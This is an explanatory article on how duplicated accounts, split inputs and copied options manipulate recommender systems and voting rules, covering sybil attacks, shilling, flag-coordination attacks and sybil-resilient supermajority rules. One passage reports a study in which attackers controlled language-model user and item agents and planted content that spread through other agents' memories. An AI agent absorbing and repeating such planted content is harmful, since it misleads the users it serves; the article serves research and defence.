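# Manipulating recommender and voting systems with duplicated or split inputs

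## What are duplicated and split inputs?

A recommender system suggests films, products, posts or songs based on what other people have chosen or praised. A voting rule picks a winner, or a whole ranking, from voters' ballots. Both are aggregation rules, procedures that turn many votes, ratings or rankings into one result, and most rely on the assumption that each input comes from a separate party. That assumption is often false online. One person can open several accounts, one seller can list the same product several times, and one company can run any number of AI agents on a single model. Any of these may change the result even if nobody's preferences have changed.

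Researchers in several fields have studied this problem. Those who design auctions and elections use the term false-name manipulation. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes it as closely related to what security researchers call a Sybil attack, where one attacker poses as many members of a network. Voting theorists have separately studied near-identical candidates.

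### What goes in

In the typical recommender that Resnick and Varian (1997) described in *Recommender Systems*, people provide recommendations, and the system aggregates them and directs them to suitable recipients. Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000), in *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, gave a formal version for collaborative filtering, the method that predicts one user's taste from other users' ratings. The input is a table with a row for each user and a column for each title, and the entry R<sub>ij</sub> is user i's rating of title j, or a blank. The filter is a function that takes the whole table and replaces blanks with predictions. Many systems of the time predicted user a's rating of title j as a weighted sum of everyone else's ratings of it,

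P<sub>aj</sub> = w<sub>1</sub>R<sub>1j</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>R<sub>2j</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>R<sub>nj</sub>,

with weights that depend on how closely each user's past ratings resemble those of user a. Anyone who can add rows to the table can therefore move the prediction, provided the new rows carry some weight. Pennock and colleagues noted how near this comes to an election: several authors in the field already called a rating a "vote".

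Ratings are now a small part of the input to recommender systems. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) separates explicit feedback, such as stars and likes, from implicit feedback, which a system infers from clicks, viewing and purchases. People give explicit feedback too rarely, while implicit feedback is plentiful but noisy, since a click may be accidental and a purchase may be a gift. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube moved from click-through rate to watch time and session length around 2011–2012, and platforms in general converged on dwell time, completion rate, shares and comments. The trade publication PPC Land reports that X's ranking code uses a user's engagement history to predict 15 kinds of reaction to candidate posts, from replies and reposts to blocks and reports. An extra account can therefore supply input just by playing a video to the end.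 Recommenders also differ in how they use input, and Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, places them on a spectrum from plain popularity counts to models that predict each individual's behaviour.

Voting rules take approvals, comparisons between two options, ratings, or rankings of some or all options. The choice of rule matters even when the ballots stay the same. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

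| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, here C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the pairwise majorities, which here form a cycle. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins. A majoritarian rule is one whose result depends only on which option wins each pairwise vote, not on the margins.

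### Copying a voter, splitting a voter, copying an option

A principal is the person or organisation whose interests an account or agent serves. A sybil account is an extra account that a principal runs and presents as a separate party.

Duplicated input occurs when one principal submits the same vote, rating or item more than once. Suppose a film site has five members and recommends any film with more likes than dislikes. Three members like film F and two, Ruth and Tom, dislike it, so the site recommends F by 3 to 2. Ruth then opens two more accounts and dislikes F from each. The count is now 3 to 4, and the site stops recommending F. Some large public votes have had rules that make duplication easy. Conitzer and Yokoo cite the "New Seven Wonders of the World" election, in which anyone could vote online with an e-mail address. The organisers also sold additional votes, although a new address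 was much cheaper.

Suppose now that the site asks each account to name one film and puts the two most-named films on its front page. Three members name F, while Ruth and Tom name G. Ruth also likes a third film, H, and wants F off the page. She can't achieve this by adding more votes for G, because F would still be in second place. But if she runs seven accounts and names G from three of them and H from the other four, then with Tom's vote G and H have four votes each and F, with three, drops off the page. Ruth has split her input by dividing her preferences among several accounts that report different things.

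A bidder in an auction can profit from splitting with far fewer accounts. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a sale of two items under the Generalized Vickrey Auction, which allots the items to maximise the total declared value and charges each winner the smallest bid that would still have won. One bidder offers 100 dollars for the pair. A rival values the pair at 80 dollars and a single item at nothing, so her honest bid loses, and a second identical bid would lose too. She instead uses two identifiers, bidding 80 dollars for the first item with one and 80 for the second with the other, and wins with a total of 160. Each identifier pays 20 dollars, because a bid of 20 alongside the other's 80 would have matched the 100. She gets the pair for 40 dollars, although the other bidder values it more highly.

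A person can copy an option without a second account. Suppose the film site features only the single most-named film, and F leads G by 3 to 2. Someone who favours G then adds two more listings of F under slightly different titles. If F's three supporters each pick a different listing, each listing gets one vote and G wins with two. In a similar example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then points out that the Chinese restaurant has two floors and treats them as separate options. The 52% divide evenly between the floors, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. The copied option loses in both cases, but copies can help it under other rules and on pages with room for many items.

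### Why equal treatment makes copying pay

Anonymity means that the result does not depend on which voter cast which vote. In the test given by Conitzer and colleagues, two voters swap ballots before handing them in, and the result must stay the same. Anonymity rules out dictatorship and also milder privileges, such as giving some people's votes more weight. Neutrality, the counterpart for options, means that a rule treats all options alike. If every voter swapped the names of two options on their ballot, the result would be the same except with those two names swapped.

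Anonymity is fair in an assembly where everyone can see the raised hands, but it also makes a voting rule treat one person's duplicated votes like votes from different people. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) defines an anonymous rule as a function of the multiset of votes, meaning which votes were cast and how often each occurs. After Ruth's manoeuvre, the multiset contains three likes and four dislikes, which seven different people could also have cast. An anonymous rule must return the same result in both cases, so if it lets four real critics outvote three admirers, it also lets Ruth do so with only Tom's honest vote added to her own.

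Rules that choose different winners from the same ballots can share this weakness. In the 23-voter example, C won under Borda, A under instant runoff and B under ranked pairs. If one of the nine voters who rank B first, C second and A third opens two more accounts and repeats that ranking, B wins under all three rules. B now has 28 Borda points to C's 27. In the instant runoff, C is still eliminated first, but B then beats A by 13 to 12. B still wins both of its pairwise contests, and therefore ranked pairs.

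Duplicating votes can help when a rule is anonymous and also counts votes, so that more votes of a kind can change the result. A rule that ignored the ballots and tossed a coin would be anonymous, but extra votes would have no effect on it. One defence is to weight accounts unequally. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function, roughly one that scores members of a network without regard to which member is which, can withstand sybil accounts, while some asymmetric functions can. Unequal weights have other uses too. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the democratic norm should apply at all when people rate an AI system's answers, since some raters are more experienced and some are influenced by others and so are not wholly independent.

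The other solution keeps anonymity but makes the outcome depend less on the number of votes. A rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by casting additional votes, whether identical to the first or different from it, though usage varies. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, use "false-name-proof" only for protection against identical extra votes and "strongly false-name-proof" when the extra votes may differ. Their distinction is close to the one between copying and splitting. They combine false-name-proofness with participation, the property that no voter ever does better by abstaining than by voting truthfully. Theorems show that few rules have both properties.

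### Copies, lies and recruits

Most work on manipulation concerns voters who lie about what they want. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a better result by lying. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate something from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the site averages the ratings, the result is 5 when everyone is honest, but the third rater can lower it to 4 by claiming 0. If the site takes the median, the same lie has no effect, because the middle rating is 6 whether she says 3 or 0.

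The median offers no such protection against copies. If the same rater opens two more accounts and enters her honest 3 from all three, the ratings are 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median is 3, as she wanted. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that, in general, enough repeated ratings can move an average or a median to practically any value. They make a similar point about elections. In a majority vote between two options, nobody has a reason to lie, but a lone supporter of one option can beat two supporters of the other by using two fake identifiers.

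So a check for sincerity would miss the problem. Each of Ruth's three dislikes states her true opinion of F, but the implied claim that three people hold that opinion is false. Split inputs can be sincere or insincere. Ruth likes both G and H, and her seven accounts name nothing she dislikes, whereas the bidder in the auction declares a value for single items that are worth nothing to her on their own.

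If Ruth instead recruits two friends to the site who also dislike F, the tally is again 3 to 4 and the result is the same. But four people really do dislike the film, so a rule that counts opinions has counted them correctly. The recorded votes are identical in the two cases, so the number of principals behind them can't be determined from the votes alone. Strangers whom Ruth pays to vote as she says fall between the two cases, because they are real people who would all pass an identity check, but their accounts serve her interests.

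### Can separate identities be assured?

If the votes do not reveal who is behind them, someone has to establish it another way. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is practically impossible in a large network without a trusted authority. He was writing about peer-to-peer systems, where computers store data or do work for one another. These systems guard against a hostile member by giving the same task to several computers, but this fails if those computers are actually one machine under different names. Douceur therefore distinguishes an entity, the actual party, from an identity, the lasting name by which others know it. Brian Zill suggested the term "Sybil attack" for one entity forging many identities.

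If no authority can vouch for newcomers, a member can admit one only by testing it directly or by trusting the word of identities it has already accepted. A direct test must set a task that one entity could not do for two identities, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit or storing a large block of data, but that the weakest honest member can still pass. An attacker with ρ times the resources of that member can therefore present ρ identities, so a server as powerful as 1,000 of the weakest machines passes as 1,000 members. The tests must also take place simultaneously, or the attacker can use the same machine to pass any number of them in turn. Storage tests partly escape this requirement because the tester can keep asking for fresh samples of the data, but they tie up most of every honest member's disk for as long as they last.

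Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers makes the problem worse. If q accepted identities are enough to vouch for a newcomer, q attackers acting together can vouch for as many invented members as they like. If honest members do not coordinate when they run their tests, even one minimally equipped machine can show a different name to each group of q members and collect their vouchers in turn. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, the machine can gain 100 accepted identities.

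A system can therefore resist such attacks only if its members have nearly equal resources, they all test all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty members in the whole system. Douceur claims that a large system can neither assume nor enforce these conditions. He proves the limits even in a setting that favours the defender, where every message between honest members arrives. His claim that the conditions are unrealistic is a judgement about actual networks, though it is hard to dispute where telephones and data centres join the same system. He also concedes that some systems may tolerate an attacker whose influence grows by a fixed factor.

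A film site, unlike a peer-to-peer network, has an operator who could act as the authority Douceur calls for. But the operator may not know who cast each vote, since Conitzer and Yokoo observe that many web applications ask only for a valid e-mail address. The operator could demand a social security number, but they expect this would cause most such services to fail, because users are extremely averse to providing one. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* also points out that the authority must itself ensure that each entity receives exactly one identity, and that Douceur gives no method for doing so. Conitzer and Yokoo accept that people will be able to take part several times, and look for rules under which taking part once is always the best choice.

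## How do copied accounts change what a recommender shows?

Collaborative filtering makes a separate prediction for each user, so the effect of a copied account depends on which users it resembles. A few copies can determine what one group of users sees while barely changing most people's recommendations. On a shared front page, by contrast, two extra dislikes count against a film equally for every visitor.

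### From similar users to a prediction

The effect is easiest to see in the nearest-neighbour method. The system stores each user's history, finds other users with similar histories, and averages those neighbours' opinions of a product. Van Roy and Yan reported in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) that Amazon, Netflix and YouTube used methods of this kind. One simple measure of similarity adds a point for each product on which two users agree and subtracts a point for each on which they disagree.

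Suppose a film site is predicting whether Nadia will like film F. She has rated four other films, and the system uses the ratings of the three most similar users who have rated F.

| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Similarity to Nadia | Film F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | like | like | dislike | like | – | ? |
| Omar | like | like | dislike | like | 4 | dislike |
| Priya | like | like | dislike | dislike | 2 | dislike |
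| Sam | like | like | like | like | 2 | like |
| Lena | dislike | dislike | like | dislike | −4 | like |

Nadia's neighbours are Omar, Priya and Sam. One of the three likes F, so the prediction is 1/3 and the site does not recommend F to her. The film's distributor then opens two accounts that agree with Nadia on all four films and also like F. Both score 4, so they replace Priya and Sam among her three neighbours. The prediction rises to 2/3, and the site recommends F to her. Her prediction would rise just as far if the site had a thousand other members with tastes unlike hers, even though two likes would barely move a site-wide average.

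The distributor does not need to know about Nadia, because a profile with common tastes will be close to many users at once. Researchers call this profile injection, or shilling. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) defines it as submitting strategically designed evaluations that push some items up or others down. False ratings also change how the system models users and items, so a small number can matter. The same paper cites work by Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian in which a single malicious bot influenced a group's collective outcome through the recommender. In an early public case in 2002, manipulation led Amazon to recommend a sex manual for gay men to people who had viewed a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist.

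In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) use "amplification" to measure a group's influence on a recommender. It is 0 if the group's effort to promote a song has no effect, 1 if the song's share of recommendations matches its share of the training data, and above 1 if the group has disproportionate influence. In their simulations with music playlists, fans who controlled as little as 0.01% of the training data could make an underrepresented artist much more visible.

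### A limit on average distortion

Van Roy and Yan asked whether some kinds of collaborative filtering put a ceiling on this influence. Let manipulators hold a share r of the accounts in the data. Now imagine a user who rates n products in turn, and whose ratings follow the probabilities that the algorithm would have predicted from honest data alone. Before each rating, compare two predictions: p, which uses only the honest data, and q, which uses everything. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

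D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)),

where the sum runs over the possible ratings s. It is zero if the predictions agree. Distortion is the expected gap, averaged over the n products.

The ceiling applies to what Van Roy and Yan call linear algorithms. If two sets of profiles are combined, a linear algorithm's prediction for a user's whole set of ratings is the average of the predictions it would make from each set separately, weighted by size. With P<sub>honest</sub> and P<sub>false</sub> for the two predictions, the combined one is

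P = (1 − r)P<sub>honest</sub> + rP<sub>false</sub>.

For every algorithm of this kind,

distortion ≤ (1/n) ln(1/(1 − r)).

If manipulators hold a tenth of the accounts and the user has rated 20 products, the distortion is at most ln(1/0.9)/20, or about 0.005. That corresponds to a typical shift of at most about 0.05 in the predicted rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. Van Roy and Yan conclude that a system which predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time could still be right 75% of the time under such an attack if it first asked each new user for 21 ratings.

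The bound follows from the weighted average. Whatever the manipulators submit, the probability of any sequence of ratings under P is at least (1 − r) times its probability under the honest data. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore at most 1/(1 − r) for the whole sequence, even if the manipulators work together and know both the algorithm and every honest rating. The gaps for the separate products add up to the gap for the whole sequence, so their total is at most ln(1/(1 − r)). Because this limit is fixed, the limit on the average gap per product falls as more products are rated.

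The user's own ratings are evidence about which data to trust. With r = 0.1, the odds on the false data start at 1 to 9. They halve each time the user gives a rating that was half as probable under the false data as under the honest data. After five such ratings, the odds are 1 to 288.

This protects the average product, but Van Roy and Yan say that it guarantees nothing about any single one. That gap is serious because a seller usually has one product to promote. If false profiles agree with honest ones about every other product, a user's other ratings provide no evidence against the false profiles, which keep their full weight of r. With r = 0.1, they could raise the predicted chance that a user likes the product from 30% to 37%. The guarantee also assumes that honest data describe the user well, which they may not do for someone with unusual tastes.

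The bound also doesn't limit r itself. If there are s false accounts for every honest one, ln(1/(1 − r)) equals ln(1 + s), which grows slowly but without limit as s increases. Under the bound, keeping the typical shift below 0.05 requires 22 ratings per user when a tenth of accounts are false, 139 when half are, and 922 when 99% are. A service that learns from everything its users watch might collect that many signals, but one that relies on star ratings would rarely collect so many.

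### Why nearest neighbours lack this protection

A linear algorithm reduces the weight of data that led to a wrong prediction. A nearest-neighbour method does not, because it ranks accounts by their similarity to the user, and an account that misled the user may still be more similar than honest ones. A false profile can rate as many products as its maker likes, so it can earn similarity points on the many products that an honest user leaves unrated.

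Van Roy and Yan construct a case in which a nearest-neighbour algorithm's error never shrinks. Every honest user likes the odd-numbered products and dislikes the even-numbered ones, but each has rated only some of them. For every honest profile, the manipulators add one that copies its ratings and fills in the missing ones with the opposite of what honest users think, so r is one half. However many products a user rates, a third of the nearest neighbours give the wrong rating for the next odd-numbered product, so the algorithm predicts 2/3 instead of 1. The typical error over all products stays at 0.24, whereas a linear algorithm facing the same share of false accounts would have an error of at most 0.06 after 100 ratings.

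Van Roy and Yan also tested the methods on real ratings from Netflix. They treated 4,000 users as honest and added enough false profiles to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the data, with each false profile promoting half of the 500 films. The distortion of the nearest-neighbour method far exceeded the bound. A linear method stayed below it, as did naive Bayes, which becomes closer to linear as the data grow. The nearest-neighbour method did improve as users rated more films, so this attack was less damaging than the constructed case. For users with long histories, naive Bayes made the smallest errors and the nearest-neighbour method the largest, so greater robustness did not reduce accuracy. None of the three methods was as accurate as Netflix's own system, but Van Roy and Yan had not tried to match it.

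Other defences work on the accounts instead of the prediction method, for instance by limiting the influence of raters with no record of accuracy. A site could also count only purchases, though Van Roy and Yan point out that it would then lose the information in page views.

### Flags that tighten the filter for everyone

Coordinated accounts can also exploit a control meant to protect users. In *With a Little Help From My Friends*, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) studied the "Not Interested" button in recommenders designed to keep unwanted content below a set limit. Some of the same researchers introduced this design in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025).

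The system estimates how likely a user is to flag each video and withholds videos above a risk threshold, which is the same for everyone. To set the threshold, it takes a sample of Q users and picks the highest value that keeps the average share of flagged videos in their recommendations, with a small correction for sample size, within a limit α. It replaces the withheld videos with ones the user has already watched and not flagged.

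Now let K of the Q users agree to flag videos. If their flags fall on videos that the system considers safe, a stricter filter removes few of them, and the system must tighten it further for everybody. The promise to ordinary users survives. De Toni and colleagues prove that the expected share of unwanted videos in their recommendations is at most

α − (K/(Q + 1)) × (the share that the group flags),

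or zero if this is negative. With a limit of 5% and a group of 1% that flags everything it sees, ordinary users would meet at most about 4%. They get less unwanted content than the platform promised, but the stricter filter also removes videos they would have enjoyed.

A small group can have this effect because hardly anyone uses the button. On Kuaishou, the video platform that supplied the data, users flag about 0.002% of the videos they see. If everyone watches the same number of videos and 1% of users flag 1% of theirs, that group produces about five times as many flags as everyone else combined.

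In the simulations, about 40 coordinated users, or 1% of the sample, reduced a standard quality score called nDCG by up to 20% for everyone else. The score measures how near the top of the list a system places the videos that a user values. A group of 0.2% that flagged a tenth of its videos lowered nDCG by 10% and cut the share of relevant videos reaching the list by 60%. In one test, up to 80% of recommendations were repeats. These are worst cases, in which the group knows the system's hidden risk estimates. When a group of 0.2% knew only the public count of likes, nDCG fell by 2% and the share of relevant videos reaching the list fell by 10%.

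When the groups flagged videos from one category, that category's exposure fell no more than when they flagged the same number of videos at random, because the filter setting depends on how many recommendations users flag, not on what the videos are about. However, De Toni and colleagues recalculated only the filter and kept the underlying recommender fixed. The result might differ on a platform that also retrained its recommender on the flags.

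The 40 users could be one person's accounts, or people paid to take part, rather than people with a shared grievance. De Toni and colleagues note that some platforms let one person create dozens of accounts, and they cite research that put the price of 100 real users who will engage with a chosen profile at $0.80 to $3. A few people acting in good faith could have a similar effect if they flag videos far more often than everyone else.

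They propose setting each user's filter from that user's own flags. Under the strongest attack, this raised nDCG by 0.3 and recall by 0.4, both on scales from 0 to 1, and cut repeats by about 99%, while still meeting the limit on unwanted content. The attackers' flags then affected only their own recommendations. As with Van Roy and Yan's bound, the protection comes from the user's own history, which new users lack. De Toni and colleagues suggest starting new users with a preset tolerance or borrowing one from friends or similar users. Borrowing would let other accounts influence the filter again, so the preset looks safer where copied accounts are common.

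### When agents pass the content on

Some newer recommenders use language-model agents to represent both users and items. The agents exchange text and keep written memories that they revise as they interact. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system with 100 user agents and data from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Attackers controlled a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the item agents, and the study measured how far planted content, such as references to an obscure theatrical genre, spread among the other agents.

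In the standard setting, the content reached 32.2% of the other user agents and 62.5% of the other item agents. A defence that identifies suspect agents and cuts their outgoing links lowered these figures to 5.9% and 47.4%. The content reached 48.0% of the other item agents with a catalogue of 200 films and 76.9% with 50 films, where each film interacts with more users.

These attackers took over existing agents instead of adding new ones, but the result is also relevant to copied accounts. In Van Roy and Yan's theorem, the manipulated share r is fixed at the start, whereas here honest agents absorb and repeat the planted content, so it can spread well beyond the accounts that introduced it. Ordinary interactions also led some agents to drop the content, and systems built on newer language models were harder to contaminate. Hu and colleagues mainly used another language model to judge which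 memories were contaminated, and they did not measure whether the recommendations got worse.

### When coordination improves recommendations

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to change other people's feeds. Some people join campaigns to help creators they believe an algorithm suppresses. A person may also have several accounts just to keep different tastes separate, without trying to influence anyone else's feed.

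Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that can't learn every preference. It finds patterns of taste in the table of ratings and drops any whose strength falls below a cut-off. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which for a group of users who all like one film is the square root of the sum of their squared ratings. Suppose 100 users each rate a popular film 1, and nine others each rate a niche film 1. The two patterns have strengths of 10 and 3. If the cut-off is 4, the system drops the second pattern and recommends the popular film to all 109 users.

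Twenty of the mainstream users now rate the niche film 0.8, although they have no interest in it. This raises the strength of the second pattern to about 4.3, and the system starts to recommend the niche film to the nine people who want it. The twenty still see the popular film, which they rated higher, so nobody is worse off. If each had given a rating of 0.5, the pattern would have stayed below the cut-off. If each had given 1.2, the system would have treated them as fans of the niche film and recommended it to them too. The general result has the same two conditions: the rating must be high enough to lift the pattern above the cut-off, but low enough that the users who give it still see what they prefer. Fedorova and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable rating where one exists.

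The twenty ratings were insincere and coordinated, as in many shilling attacks. A single fan of the niche film could have achieved the same improvement with twenty fake accounts, each rating the popular film 1 and the niche film 0.8. So coordination and extra accounts don't by themselves show that recommendations have become worse. The platform also gains in the model, whether it values accurate recommendations or total engagement.

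The model assumes that participants know which item deserves support and how strongly to rate it. In a simulation that used data from the book site Goodreads and relaxed some of the theoretical assumptions, the campaign still improved recommendations for the niche readers it targeted and barely affected overall accuracy. But the campaign enlisted 80% of the readers who mainly read popular books, a far larger group than the one that damaged recommendations in De Toni and colleagues' experiments.

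## Can majority rules withstand people who vote many times?

A recommender that predicts for each user separately can use that user's own history to limit the harm from copied accounts. There is no such history to use when a vote gives everyone the same result, and most groups follow the majority. The median extends majority rule from two options to a scale. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", the median vote is the answer that more than half of the voters gave.

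### How far copies move a median

Suppose nine members of a film site rate a film 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The median and the mean are both 3. If a member who gave the film 4 exaggerates and claims 5, the mean rises to 3.11 and the median stays at 3. Exaggeration also moved only the mean in the earlier example with three raters.

Copies can move both. Suppose the member who gave the film 5 repeats that rating from extra accounts:

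| Extra ratings of 5 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.36 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.62 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.94 |

The first two copies don't change the median, whereas every copy raises the mean. With eight copies, the 5s make up nine of the 17 ratings, so the median is 5, while the mean is still below 4. The median therefore does better than the mean against a few copies but worse once the copied rating is in the majority, at least on a scale with fixed ends. On an open-ended scale, such as the size of a budget, a single false entry can move the mean by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the honest entries as long as they outnumber the false ones.

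That guarantee offers little protection when there are only two options, because the honest votes usually include both. In a close vote, one extra account can decide the result.

### A majority large enough to absorb false accounts

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, assume that some sybil accounts will always escape detection. They ask how large a majority a proposal must win before a group can be sure that most honest voters want it. Rules that are wholly immune to extra votes barely respond to votes at all, so Shahaf and colleagues accept weaker protection and favor the status quo, which stays in force unless enough people vote to change it. Safety means that sybil accounts can't change the status quo against the will of the honest voters. Liveness means that honest voters can still change it when sybil accounts vote against the change.

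Let s be the share of all votes that come from sybil accounts, and suppose that every honest voter takes part. For safety, the worst case is that all the sybil accounts support the proposal. If it gets more than 1/2 + s/2 of the votes, the honest votes for it exceed

(1/2 + s/2) − s = (1 − s)/2.

That is half of the honest share, so most honest voters support the proposal. With any lower threshold, the sybil accounts and slightly less than half of the honest voters could pass it between them. For liveness, the worst case is that all the sybil accounts vote against. Even a unanimous honest vote then supplies only 1 − s, so it succeeds only if

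1 − s > 1/2 + s/2, that is, s < 1/3.

Take 100 votes of which 20 are sybil, so that s = 0.2. Under simple majority rule, the 20 could pass a proposal with the help of just 31 of the 80 honest voters. The safe rule asks for more than 60 votes, so the 20 need at least 41 honest supporters, who are a majority of the 80. If the sybil accounts oppose the proposal instead, it needs 61 honest votes. In general, the honest support needed against united sybil opposition is more than 1/2 + s/(1 − s), which rises steeply:

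| Sybil share of votes | Votes needed for change | Honest support needed if all sybil accounts oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | over 50% | over 50% |
| 10% | over 55% | over 61% |
| 20% | over 60% | over 75% |
| 30% | over 65% | over 92% |
| one third | over two thirds | out of reach |

No voting rule can guarantee both safety and liveness once sybil accounts make up a third of the voters. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* by comparing electorates that cast identical votes. Suppose 60 honest voters support a proposal and 30 sybil accounts oppose it. Liveness requires that a unanimous honest vote can win, so the proposal must pass. But the same votes could come from 30 honest voters and 30 sybil accounts in favour, with 30 honest voters against. Honest voters are then evenly divided, so safety requires keeping the status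 quo. Because the count is 60 to 30 in both cases, any rule must give the same result in both and will be wrong in one.

How well the threshold works depends on how accurately the group estimates s. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for instance by looking at their Facebook profiles, and adding a margin for error. If a group assumes 10% when the true share is 20%, it requires more than 55 votes in 100, and the 20 sybil accounts can win with the support of 36 of the 80 honest voters, or 45%. An attacker who builds convincing profiles therefore gains both extra votes and a lower estimate of s.

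The same reasoning leads to a more cautious median. Suppose the nine ratings above are votes on a club's monthly fee, which is now 2 dollars, and four sybil accounts vote for 5. The median of the 13 votes is 4. The rule of Shahaf and colleagues discards the top four votes, as if they were all sybil votes, and takes the median of the rest, which is 3, the honest median. Since that is above 2, the fee rises to 3. But if the four accounts vote for 1 instead, the median of all 13 votes is 2 and the fee stays the same, although six of the nine honest members wanted an increase.

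When there are several proposals on the ballot, the winner must beat the status quo by the enlarged majority. It must also beat, by the same majority, every other proposal that beats the status quo by that much. If no proposal meets both conditions, the status quo stays in place.

All these rules give up neutrality by favouring the status quo, which helps anyone who profits from it. In the group of 100, 20 sybil accounts and 20 honest voters can block a change that the other 60 honest voters want. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) argues that the status quo deserves special treatment for reasons unrelated to sybil accounts. If a city asks residents where to move a hospital and lists only new sites, it has already decided that the hospital will move. The paper also cites an example by Richelson in which nine voters rank three proposals and the status quo. One proposal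 wins a simple count of first places with four, but the other five voters prefer the status quo to it.

These are good reasons to put the status quo on every ballot, but not to let it win when honest voters oppose it by 60 to 20. The group accepts that outcome for the sake of safety. Shapiro and Talmon quote the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that the status quo has "a built-in edge over all alternative proposals", but he was speaking mainly of legislation, not of elections to office. The drawback is most serious when the status quo is what people are aggrieved about, or when a group has to choose someone and cannot realistically leave the post empty.

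### When honest voters stay at home

The one-third limit depends on every honest voter voting. People who run sybil accounts have a strong incentive to vote with them, while many honest voters abstain. Meir and colleagues therefore judge safety by the wishes of all honest voters, including those who abstain. Their rule adds "virtual" votes for the status quo and then follows the simple majority. When everyone votes, this is equivalent to the supermajority rule. If 20 of 100 votes are sybil, 20 virtual votes raise the total to 120, and a proposal again needs more than 60.

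Now let h be the share of people who are honest but stay at home, and let both s and h be shares of everyone entitled to vote, sybil accounts included. In the worst case for safety, all the absent voters prefer the status quo. The rule then needs virtual votes equal to s + h, with s to cancel the sybil accounts and h to stand in for the absent. For liveness, the honest voters who do turn up must outnumber the sybil accounts and the virtual votes together:

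1 − s − h > s + (s + h), that is, 3s + 2h < 1.

In the group of 100 with 20 sybil accounts, the sybils can block a change to the status quo once 20 of the 80 honest voters stay away. Even if the remaining 60 all vote for the change, the 20 sybil votes and 40 virtual votes against it produce a tie, which leaves the status quo in place. The condition is demanding even without sybil accounts, because more than half of the voters must turn out.

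The rule can withstand more sybils if the people who stay at home hold the same mix of opinions as those who vote. The votes cast then already represent the absent, so s virtual votes are enough and the condition becomes 3s + h < 1. Equivalently, sybil accounts must cast fewer than a third of the votes. In a finite electorate, safety then holds with high probability rather than certainty, because those who vote may by chance be unrepresentative. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on either limit.

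The difference between the two conditions is large when turnout is low. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. If those 4,800 voters were a random sample, the rule could withstand almost 2,400 sybil accounts, but otherwise no rule could guarantee both safety and liveness, even without sybil accounts. People with a strong interest in a decision are probably more likely to vote on it, so it would be unwise to assume that voters are a random sample. Meir and colleagues also consider letting absent voters delegate their votes to the active voter whose views are closest to their own, and find that this works well even when few honest voters are active.

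### When an extra vote hurts the person who casts it

An extra truthful vote can never harm the person who casts it when a simple majority decides between two options, but it can when there are more options. Many voting theorists hold that a rule should elect the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes, whenever there is one. If a cycle of majorities leaves no such option, the rule needs another way to decide. Maximin, for example, elects the option whose largest pairwise defeat is smaller than any other option's.

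Suppose ten people vote on four options, and one of them is Ines, who ranks them A, B, C, D.

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Ines | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D, C, A, B |
| 4 | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B, D |

B loses only to A, by 6 to 4. At worst, C loses to D by 7 to 3, D loses to B by 7 to 3, and A loses to C by 9 to 1. Maximin elects B, Ines's second choice, because B's worst defeat has the smallest margin, two votes.

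Ines then opens two more accounts and repeats her honest ranking from both. Her extra votes for A over B widen A's win to 8 to 4, so B's heaviest defeat grows to four votes. Her extra votes for C over D narrow D's win over C to 7 to 5. B also beats C by 7 to 5, so C's heaviest defeat shrinks to two votes. Maximin elects C, her third choice.

Theorists call this the no-show paradox, because the people who cast such votes would have done better to stay at home. A rule that avoids it satisfies participation. In the 1980s, Hervé Moulin proved that no rule can both satisfy participation and always elect the Condorcet winner when there are at least four options and 25 voters. With three options, maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order does both.

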